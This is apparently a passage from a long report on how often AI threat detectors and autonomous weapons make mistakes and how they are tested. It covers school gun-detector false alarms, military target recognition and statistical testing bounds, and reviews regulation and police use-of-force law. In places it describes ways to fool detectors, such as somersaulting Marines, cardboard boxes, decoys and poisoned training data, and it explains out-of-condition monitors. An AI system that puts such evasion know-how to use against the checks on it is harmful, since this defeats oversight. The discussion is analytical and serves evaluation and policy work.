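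Another approach detects concealed weapons by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off such a system after it confused weapons with binders, metal bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said the system was "not near" that. CurvePoint, the developer, said the school was a test site and blamed environmental conditions. Even at 95% accuracy, if that meant clearing 95% of harmless students, a school of 2,000 would stop about 100 of them every morning.

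Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions an AI system that identified six real firearms in one school district. Calculating its hit rate would also require the number of guns it missed, and a district usually learns of a missed gun only if someone finds or fires it.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged something in his hand as a gun, with 90% probability, according to a lawsuit the four students later filed. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that Omnilert's own reviewers then looked at the image, thought the object closely resembled a gun and forwarded the image.

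The timeline below comes from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) and The Banner.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert to school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
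| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the students' account of what happened next. Eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched all four. After the officers found no weapon, one said, "It's the Omnilert."

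Human review corrected the software's mistake within two minutes, but the police still arrived seventeen minutes later because the person who called them had not received the cancellation. The alert also lost its uncertainty as it was passed on, so a probability attached to an unclear image reached the officers as a report of a person with a weapon. Such a report leads officers to expect a gun, and in the simulator experiments, officers who expected an attack shot more readily.

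Maryland's education inspector general investigated the alert, which, according to The Banner, went to five people from the school system and ten from the police. The school system had authorized only some recipients to validate or cancel alerts. The others received alerts "for awareness purposes" but could still start a police response. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of texts, and training staff and police twice a year.

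Nearby Charles County sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Banner that the system had produced no false positives. But he also described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, so he apparently counts a toy gun as a correct detection. A district that counted toys as false alarms could report a much higher false-positive rate from the same alerts.

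People also disagreed about what the image looked like. An Omnilert spokesman blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said most people would still think it was a gun. Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. If that is right, the object-recognition software was responding partly to his posture.

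Allen is Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software doesn't use race, but WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Allen's grandfather rejects this. Leaving race out of the inputs isn't enough to show equal treatment, because a detector might make more mistakes about dark-skinned people if a dark object has less contrast against a dark hand. Comparing false-alarm rates across groups would be a better test.

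In November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county and school officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation* says the students want a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

### What the alert figures leave out

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. At these rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flags would have reached the schools, and fewer than four would have required notifying the police.

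The lawsuit cites these findings as evidence that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but Matthews points out that this is an overstatement, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also can't give a false-alarm rate per student, because nobody counted the harmless students who didn't trigger an alert. They do show that the system depends heavily on people to discard its mistakes.

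Reviewing hundreds of harmless alerts may make people worse at spotting a real gun and too ready to press "cancel". In a 2005 experiment, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools among overlapping objects in a simulated baggage check. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. At Kenwood, the pressure was instead toward confirming the alert, because Omnilert's reviewers were looking at an enlarged image that the software had already labelled as a possible gun.

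The false-alarm figures also don't measure misses. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a fellow student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which used Omnilert's detection software. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the software was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose that camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit what the software can detect. A better detector would not have helped if the gun never appeared clearly on camera. No court has yet ruled on the student's claims.

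### Military target recognition

In 2016, Sizhe Chen and colleagues reported that their network identified ten types of vehicle with about 99% accuracy on MSTAR, a public collection of American military radar images widely used in research. But each test image contained one of the ten types, so the network never had to decide whether a vehicle was military. In 2023, Weijie Li and colleagues found that networks trained on MSTAR relied partly on the background, so they may fail when a vehicle is on different ground.

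Project Maven, the American programme behind the Maven Smart System, scored much lower in the field. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in one army corps correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. These figures are dated, because developers have had almost three years to improve the software. They also don't show how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

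The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 are the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, according to a CSIS analyst cited in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains that an operator apparently programs this kind of drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where its software chooses the final target.

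Evidence suggests that no one was steering the drones that attacked the city. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the one that killed three civilians was flying in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Ukrainian experts found unencrypted files on its onboard computer, including terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of target the software had learned to attack. This account depends on Ukrainian officials and specialists. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians.

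The evidence that the drones acted autonomously is stronger than any evidence about their accuracy. Some exploded and others failed to detonate, but calculating an error rate would require knowing what each drone selected and what it should have selected.

### Red crosses and other protected signs

A weapon also has to recognize what it must not attack. Medical units in war mark their vehicles and buildings with a red cross, red crescent or red crystal. A detector trained to identify only types of military vehicle has no label for these emblems, so it may classify an armoured ambulance as a troop carrier if the two share a hull design.

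Some sensors may not pick up the emblem. A thermal camera measures heat, and red and white paint at the same temperature can look alike. The technical annex to Additional Protocol I, revised in 1993, therefore recommends painting the red part over a black primer so that infrared instruments can recognize the emblem more easily. This helps only if the crew has used the primer and the weapon's software is designed to detect the emblem. Mud, camouflage netting or a steep viewing angle can still hide it.

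High overall accuracy can hide repeated errors on a rare class of vehicle. If a test set of 1,000 vehicles includes five marked ambulances, a system could mistake all five for troop carriers and still score 99.5%.

### Why scores fall in the field

Developers usually test a detector on images resembling those it learned from. Snow, dusk or a different camera changes the patterns it relies on. In 2021 Defense One reported that an experimental US Air Force program for finding missiles was right only about 25% of the time when given data from a different sensor at a different angle, although its confidence score was around 90%. A commander who trusted the score would have had no warning that the program was usually wrong.

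People can also avoid detection on purpose. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight American Marines had to reach a robot without its camera system detecting them. Engineers had trained the system on people walking. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, though a human sentry would probably have noticed a moving box. The test was small, and newer systems may handle these tricks, but an enemy can keep looking for new ones.

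Decoys exploit false positives. A wooden gun or an inflatable tank can match a target profile closely enough to attract a weapon, and decoys can be cheaper when the profile relies more on outward shape. The attacker usually just wastes a munition, but if the decoy stands beside an occupied house, the people inside may die.

Rare objects cause errors even when no one is trying to deceive the system. A training set may contain thousands of images of rifles but only a few of crutches, tripods or leaf blowers. Collecting more examples helps with the objects developers think of, but they are unlikely to think of everything a person might carry past a camera. A busy camera network will eventually record many of the objects they missed.

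### Guns, threats and faces

Detecting guns more accurately would not solve the problem of deciding who is a threat. According to Gizmodo, an Evolv scanner failed to detect an off-duty police officer's gun. The scanner missed a weapon, but not a threat if the officer meant no harm. A perfect gun detector would have sounded an alarm for both the officer and an attacker carrying the same pistol.

Vision-language models can describe a whole scene and answer questions about it. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested whether such models can detect when a picture contains too little evidence to answer a question. It presented eight models with 1,505 cropped photographs of adult faces. Nine multiple-choice questions concerned law enforcement, including whether the person was likely to pose a security threat and whether anything might justify police force. The correct answer to eight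 of these was "cannot tell". The other asked whether any object could be mistaken for a weapon, and the correct answer was no.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best on these questions, with 86.4% correct, while Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision got 7.0%. The average was 60.0%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 45.7%, compared with 82.8% for its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL. An update could leave a buyer with a much less cautious system than the version they approved.

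Khazaie and colleagues marked a model wrong whether it labelled someone a threat or not a threat, so Llama's 7.0% score doesn't mean that it labelled 93% of faces as threats. Both labels are still unsupported, and a guard who relied on them could ignore a real threat or shoot someone who posed none.

Checking only for equal treatment would have missed much of this problem. On the law-enforcement questions, the rate of unfavourable answers differed between racial groups by an average of 2.1 percentage points. Across all subjects, when questions asked for a role or status that could not be determined from the face, Llama gave one 99.0% of the time. The gap between demographic groups was only 0.7 percentage points because Llama guessed about nearly everyone.

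The test used cropped faces, which leave out hands, movement and surroundings, so it doesn't measure how well a model would recognize an actual attack. Khazaie and colleagues did not report confidence intervals, and all eight models date from 2025 or earlier. But a weapon that used such a model would have to treat "cannot tell" as an unknown condition and hold fire, and even the best model answered about one question in seven incorrectly.

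## Testing a system before it is authorized

Schools and transit police learned how often their weapon detectors were wrong largely by using them. An army that learned about an autonomous weapon this way could kill people in the process, so testers have to find out beforehand how often the weapon makes each kind of mistake and in what conditions. They also need to know whether the figures still hold after a software update.

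### From requirements to retesting

Suppose an army wants to buy the weapon described earlier, which searches a valley for one type of self-propelled gun. Officials first have to write a requirement specific enough for a test to show that the weapon doesn't meet it. "Reliably identifies enemy guns" can't be tested because it gives no error rate and no conditions. A better requirement would be that in daylight and dry weather, at up to two kilometres, the weapon must attack fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the other vehicles it examines. Officials also need to limit how many of the guns it can miss, because otherwise a weapon that never fired would pass.

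Engineers then test the parts separately. They run the classifier on labelled images that were not used to develop it, compare the navigation unit's readings with surveyed points, and check that the abort command works. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, recommend keeping a record of each autonomous function, with its known risks and what people should watch for at every stage from design to deployment. For software that recognizes people by face or posture, their questions include whether it can detect that someone is wounded or surrendering, and whether a disguise or decoy defeats it.

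Parts that work separately can still fail when combined. If the classifier takes half a second to label an image and the drone is turning, the tracking software may attach the label "gun" to a tractor parked next to the gun. Simulation lets engineers run the whole system through many such cases. Live trials on a range then show whether real sensors and vehicles behave as simulated. Many of these trials don't involve firing, because a crew can carry the weapon's sensor under an aircraft and record what the weapon would have attacked.

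Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States, which is not a party, requires legal reviews under its own policy. A rifle is easy to review because the soldier does the discriminating. Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon need its error rates and the conditions in which testers measured them, because trials in a desert can't show that the weapon would be lawful in a town.

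A software update can invalidate many of these results. If engineers retrain the classifier to recognize guns under snow camouflage, it may get worse at recognizing tractors, because the same network handles both. Testers therefore repeat earlier tests after each change, which engineers call regression testing. A weapon that kept learning in the field would keep changing after it was tested, and Lundgren and Wood write that such systems almost certainly could not go through the testing that armies require.

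### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09) covers most of these stages for American forces. Developers must show through realistic tests that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Its design must also make failures unlikely and limit the damage they do.

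Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the Pentagon's research chief for development and its acquisition chief for fielding. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. After smaller changes, testers must still check that the safety features work.

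Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised guns like Phalanx that defend a crewed ship against sudden attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review's requirements when the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An auditor can easily check whether three officials signed, but an outsider would need the test data to judge whether the tests were realistic enough.

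### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

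p ≈ 3/n

After 60 live firings without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the weapon fails less than about 5% of the time. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Trials for false alarms must also present something the weapon could wrongly attack, so flights over empty ground don't count.

A single failure raises the bound by more than half.

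| Failures | Upper bound after 30,000 trials | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 2.6 in 10,000 | 77,500 |

Even one failure in 30,000 trials means the weapon has not met the requirement. It could still pass if testers ran about 17,400 more trials without another failure. Testers should decide in advance when to allow extra trials, because a tester who keeps going until the result looks good is more likely to pass a bad weapon.

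A weapon that meets the requirement can also fail the test. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake. Correcting the fault creates a new version of the software, which the earlier trials did not test. The count therefore restarts at zero unless engineers can show that the change did not affect the rest of the weapon's behaviour.

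The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and trials in similar scenes are not. Suppose the 30,000 trials are images from 100 flights, with 300 images per flight. Images from one flight share the same light and ground, and often the same tractor. A weapon that labels the tractor correctly in one frame will probably do so in the next, so the second frame adds little evidence. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by a design effect:

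1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of images per flight, and r is the correlation between results from the same flight. If r is 0.1, the design effect is about 31, so the 30,000 images are equivalent to about 970 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 320. If every image from a flight always gave the same result, the images would be equivalent to 100 independent trials, and the bound would be 3%. Testers can't estimate r from a record with no failures, so they have to assume a value or count each flight as one trial.

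### Generating simulated scenes

Nobody is likely to stage 30,000 different scenes on a range, so most trials have to take place in simulation. Engineers list the conditions that might matter, such as weather, viewing angle, the number of people and what they are carrying. A program chooses a value for each condition, places the objects in a digital landscape and calculates what the camera would record. The weapon's software then processes the image as it would a real one. Testers know the right answer because the program placed every object. They can also replay a recorded flight with one change, such as adding a child standing behind the gun.

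Testing every combination of conditions is rarely possible. Ten conditions with five values each produce about 9.8 million combinations. Testers often cover only every pair of values, such as snow with low sun, which takes at least 25 scenes and usually a few dozen. In 2004 Richard Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in the conventional software they studied involved at most six conditions, and often only one or two. Neural networks may not follow this pattern. Testing in pairs could miss a mistake that happens only when snow, low sun and a man on crutches appear together. No method covers a condition that engineers left off the list.

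Most randomly sampled scenes are also easy cases. A search program can instead keep adjusting a scene until the software fails, as Ritchie Lee and colleagues did in 2015 with a system for preventing aircraft collisions. This finds faults quickly, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the search favors hard scenes. Testers who sample difficult scenes more heavily can still estimate the rate if they know how common each kind of scene really is. If the simulator shows snow at dusk 100 times as often as it occurs in the valley, each failure in those scenes counts as a hundredth of a failure. Weather records would show how often it snows at dusk, but there are no records of how often a surveyor with a tripod stands near an enemy gun.

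### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

The 3/n bound from simulated trials applies only to the failure rate in simulation. Testers can estimate how far this differs from the rate in the field by recreating their field trials in the simulator, scene by scene. Suppose they run 200 scenes both ways, and the weapon fails in ten scenes in the field but only two in the simulator. The simulator has understated the failure rate about fivefold, so a simulated rate of 1 in 10,000 might mean about 1 in 2,000 in the field. With so few failures, the fivefold figure is very rough.

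Testers should also check whether the same scenes cause failures in simulation and on the range. If both simulated failures happened in scenes that the weapon handled correctly on the range, the simulator is producing failures that don't occur there and missing the ones that do. Comparing the weapon's confidence scores in the simulated and real versions of each scene can reveal differences that a pass or fail result would not show.

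These comparisons cover only scenes that testers can stage. A test range can provide tractors, smoke and actors pretending to surrender, but not a town under bombardment. The size of the gap is unknown for scenes that testers cannot stage, which are the ones where an army would most like to rely on simulation.

### What engineers can prove

Engineers can prove some properties without trials. To prove that a weapon never fires outside its area, they describe its controller as a set of states and the steps between them. They show that the trigger is off at the start, and that every step that could leave it on also checks that the weapon's estimate of the target's position is inside the area. Therefore, no sequence of steps can end with the trigger on and the estimated position outside. The proof covers every possible flight, including those nobody would have thought to test.

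Engineers can't prove in the same way that the classifier is right, because they would need to define a picture of a gun in terms of pixels, and nobody has such a definition. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks designed to stop drones from colliding, but those networks were small and took in a few numbers, such as distance and speed, for which engineers could write down the correct response. For images, researchers can sometimes prove that tiny changes to the pixels won't alter a label, but the original label may be wrong.

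| Claim about the weapon | Support | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never fires outside its area | Proof | Position error exceeds the assumed 30 metres |
| Never fires after the time limit | Proof | The clock is wrong |
| Never fires without a commander's code | Proof | Someone steals the code |
| Position error stays below 30 metres | Estimate from measurements | An enemy jams satellite navigation |
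| Rarely mistakes a tractor for a gun | Estimate from trials | The tractor or the light is unlike those in the trials |
| Detects nearly everyone within r metres | Estimate from trials | Someone is lying down or hidden by smoke |

A maker who advertises a "formally verified" weapon should say which properties engineers proved and what they assumed. Most of the risk to civilians inside the area comes from the estimates in the last two rows.

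### The comparison with self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have faced the same statistical problem. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organization, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they killed people no more often than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years.

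The industry partly avoided this problem by measuring more frequent events. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025, about a fifth of the RAND figure. That was too few for firm conclusions about deaths but enough to show that Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Weapons testers could use a similar method. Wrongful strikes should be rare, but testers can fly a sensor without a warhead and count its smaller errors, such as briefly labelling a bus as a gun, which may be numerous.

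In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) concludes that some hidden faults show up only in real-world testing, and that relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights. Cummings, an engineering professor, wants governments to build physical test ranges for military AI and agree on standard evaluations. She prefers strict testing to an outright ban on AI in weapons, though she considers generative AI highly unsuitable for them.

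A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the kind of fault she means. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision as a side impact and pulled the car towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision. The developers had not anticipated a person trapped underneath, and a simulator built by people who made the same oversight would probably have left that case out.

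Autonomous weapons are harder to test than self-driving cars. A taxi company can drive millions of test miles on the streets where it will operate, with a safety driver at the wheel. An army usually can't rehearse in the enemy's towns, and it can't let a weapon make real mistakes in order to count them. The weapon will also face people who are trying to fool it, which is rare for a car.

### ASIMOV

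In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) to measure whether autonomous systems are ready for ethically difficult situations. That December the agency announced contracts with seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales, to develop benchmarks. DARPA said the contractors would not be building weapons.

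One way to test a system is to generate many military scenarios, rate how ethically difficult each one is, and assess how well the system handles them as the difficulty increases. One contractor, CoVar, planned to represent each scenario and the commander's intent as a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Testers would be able to change a single link, for example to make an empty building occupied, and check whether the system's behaviour changed as it should.

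A difficulty scale would help because counting trials treats easy and hard scenes alike. Passing 30,000 scenes with a lone tank in a field is weaker evidence that a weapon can discriminate than passing 3,000 with ambulances and refugees nearby. But a benchmark also needs an agreed correct answer for each scene, and testers can supply one more easily for whether a building is occupied than for whether the expected harm is excessive.

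DARPA is not known to have published scores for any fielded weapon, so ASIMOV's main public result so far is a method. Outsiders can't tell whether a high score predicts fewer wrongful attacks until they can see the scenarios and the scores.

### An opponent who changes the test

All these calculations assume that the weapon will meet the same mix of conditions in use as in testing, but an enemy has good reason to change the mix. Suppose a weapon fails in only 1 of 10,000 test scenes, the one where a gun has a farm trailer hitched behind it. Once the enemy discovers this weakness, they may hitch trailers to all their guns, and the failure rate would then approach 100%.

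The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation lists several ways to exploit a weapon's software, including corrupting its training data, jamming it and feeding it deceptive inputs. The group wants Congress to require AI systems to meet standards for robustness and human oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract, and to require a standard document listing each system's tests, training data and known failure modes.

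Testers can use a red team, people whose job is to defeat the weapon, and Directive 3000.09's language on adaptive adversaries suggests this approach. A red team's failure to find a weakness is useful evidence, but it can't give a 95% confidence bound, because that requires random sampling and an enemy doesn't choose tactics at random.

The usual reply to the problem of untested conditions is to use the weapon only in the conditions testers covered, and to have it hold fire when a monitor detects a departure from them. If the trials took place in daylight and dry weather on open ground, the commander doesn't launch in fog or over a town. This keeps the test results relevant to how the weapon is used, and it gives commanders who want to use it in more conditions a reason to pay for more testing.

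How well this works depends on how reliably the monitor detects conditions outside those tested. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 possible attacks fall within the tested conditions, where the weapon makes a mistake once in 10,000 attacks. The other 500 fall outside them, where it makes a mistake 20% of the time. A monitor that catches 90% of those 500 stops 450 attacks and lets 50 through, of which ten are mistakes. The attacks within tested conditions add about one more. Ten of the 11 mistakes therefore come from cases the monitor missed, and further testing in the approved conditions would barely reduce the total. The army would do better to improve the monitor or choose missions that rarely go outside the tested conditions.

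An enemy can also exploit the restriction. Smoke might keep the weapon from being used, and a disguise that looks ordinary enough won't trigger the monitor. But holding fire at least means that many of the enemy's tricks make the weapon pass up a valid target rather than attack civilians.

### A five-second window for a human decision

ARI also proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would exclude time-critical defences, presumably including missile interceptors.

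Supervision can become a formality because people tend to accept what a machine recommends, and they check less when it works faster than they can think. ARI argues that an operator with less than a few seconds to decide may approve whatever appears. A legal minimum would also make human involvement the default, so someone would have to justify full autonomy as an exception.

The rule would be easy to audit, since a log can record when the target appeared and when the weapon fired. Five seconds is also far longer than the third to half a second officers in Tempe needed to respond to lights, but checking a target is a different task. At Kenwood High School, reviewers took between one and two minutes to cancel the alert about a bag of crisps. An operator who receives a new target every five seconds would have no time to consult a map or ask for another camera angle, even though each decision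 would comply with the rule.

An experiment could test whether five seconds is the right figure. Researchers would show operators a stream of proposed targets, some of them wrong, and vary the time available. If operators caught 30% of the wrong targets in five seconds and 80% in 20 seconds, legislators could see how many more errors operators miss under the shorter limit. The result would probably differ between a lone ship at sea and a truck in a crowded street, which would be a reason not to set a single limit for all weapons.

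Waivers are a bigger problem. ARI considers lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, but also a case where mistakes are especially dangerous because nobody can intervene. A drone without a link can't give a distant operator five seconds to decide, so either the law would keep such drones out of use or commanders would waive it in the cases that worry ARI most.

### The UN talks and the American defence bill

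No treaty sets specific testing standards for autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, shows what governments had provisionally accepted by December 2025. It says that states should conduct legal reviews, review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and carry out tests that include realistic simulations. It also calls for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, which would narrow the conditions that testers have to cover. The draft contains no error rates, and its testing provisions are worded as recommendations rather than binding requirements.

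The text changed before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

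The review conference in November did not start those negotiations. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties told the expert group to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m. on the final Saturday. By 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had disappeared.

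The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Nothing changes for testers until at least 2028. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons, but each decides how much evidence is enough.

In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write Directive 3000.09's review process into statute, which would stop the Pentagon from dropping the review on its own. At present the Pentagon can rewrite the directive itself. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that the president's order to update the directive came with an instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of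 AI.

According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also specify criteria for testing and require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, which would be difficult for munitions that fly without a radio link. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The office may struggle to do so because this year's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

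The committee's text, which may change before it becomes law, would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers could use this record to check their predicted error rates against those seen in service. But like the records of police shootings, it could not be used to calculate a false-alarm rate unless it also counted the objects that weapons correctly did not attack.

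## Judging a use of force afterwards

Someone has to decide which attacks were wrongful before they can be recorded as such. When a person fired the shot, investigators depend heavily on that person's account of what they saw and believed. An autonomous weapon has no beliefs, but it can store much of what it detected, and investigators can rerun its software on the same data.

### Philadelphia's two boards

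After an American police shooting, a prosecutor decides whether to charge the officer with a crime, and the department decides whether the officer broke its policy. The person shot, or the family, can also sue. In civil court they have to show only that the force was more likely than not unreasonable. But under qualified immunity, officers don't have to pay damages unless earlier court decisions had made clear that such conduct was unlawful.

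Fachner and Carter describe how Philadelphia investigated an officer's use of force. A supervisor asked the officer for urgent facts, such as where the evidence was and whether a suspect was still at large, then drove the officer to internal affairs headquarters. Homicide detectives took the case if someone had died or was likely to, or if a bullet had hit an officer. Local detectives took all other cases. Internal affairs then sent the file to the district attorney.

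Nobody interviewed the officer in detail until the district attorney had declined to bring charges, which took an average of 115 days in 2013. The department could order an officer to answer questions, but prosecutors can't use answers given under such an order, so the department waited to avoid contaminating the criminal case. The officer, who was the most important witness, then had to recall a few seconds from almost four months earlier. Fachner and Carter recommended an interview within 72 hours, with the answers kept from prosecutors.

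Four deputy commissioners, sitting as the Use of Force Review Board, then read the file, heard a briefing and voted on whether the officer had followed policy. If they found a violation, the case could go to the Police Board of Inquiry, where a captain, a lieutenant and an officer of the accused's rank heard witnesses from both sides. For shootings between 2007 and 2013, the Board of Inquiry heard cases against 88 officers from 57 incidents.

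| Outcome | Officers |
|---|---|
| Not guilty | 16 |
| Training and counselling | 27 |
| Official reprimand | 21 |
| Suspension of 1 to 30 days | 18 |
| Termination | 5 |
| Retired | 1 |

The 57 incidents are about one in six of the city's 364 shootings in those years. The figures don't separate officers who misjudged a threat from those who broke some other rule, such as the ban on shooting at vehicles, so they don't show how many shootings were mistaken.

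Of the 88 officers, 43 received no formal discipline. Fachner and Carter concluded that the Police Board of Inquiry had in effect invalidated the deputy commissioners' findings in these cases. This is clearly true of the 16 officers the board found not guilty, but the board may have thought that some of the 27 it sent for training had broken the policy in a minor way. The disagreement doesn't show which body was right. The board heard witnesses, which the deputy commissioners did not, but its members were closer in rank to the accused. Fachner and Carter proposed a single board that could call witnesses and would include at least one citizen.

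### What the case files lacked

Both boards depended on what investigators had written down. For Fachner and Carter, four experienced investigators from outside the department rated 35 randomly chosen case files and gave them an average of 3.2 out of 5. The department typed up interviews instead of recording them, and some of the typed versions read more like summaries than transcripts. Only 60% of the files contained a chronology of the incident, and 54% gave the time of the shots.

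Four files examined the officers' tactics and one discussed de-escalation. None addressed whether the officers had run out of alternatives. Since *Barnes v. Felix*, American courts have had to consider what happened before the shot, and files like these would contain little information about it.

People outside the department had even less information. In 2013 it refused to give its shooting files to the city's civilian oversight commission, but the following year it began publishing summaries and outcomes online.

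### Honest and reasonable belief

American judges applying the *Graham* test disregard what an officer actually believed. British law gives the officer's belief much more weight, and lawyers spent years arguing over whether an honest belief is enough.

On 11 December 2015 a Metropolitan Police officer known in court as W80 shot Jermaine Baker dead in a car in north London. Police were trying to stop a gang from freeing a prisoner on his way to court. W80 said that Baker's hands moved quickly towards a bag on his chest and that he thought Baker was reaching for a gun. Baker was unarmed, though there was an imitation gun in the back of the car.

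Prosecutors brought no charges. English criminal law judges a defendant on the facts as he honestly believed them to be, even if the belief was mistaken and unreasonable. The police watchdog still directed the force to hold a misconduct hearing. It argued that such hearings should apply the civil test, under which a mistaken belief must be reasonable as well as honest. In July 2023 the UK Supreme Court agreed with the watchdog.

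The table compares the tests, assuming that the shot would have been justified if the belief had been true.

| The officer's belief | American constitutional test | English criminal test | English civil test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and reasonable | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Honest but unreasonable | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Not honestly held, though a reasonable officer would have held it | Passes | Fails | Fails |

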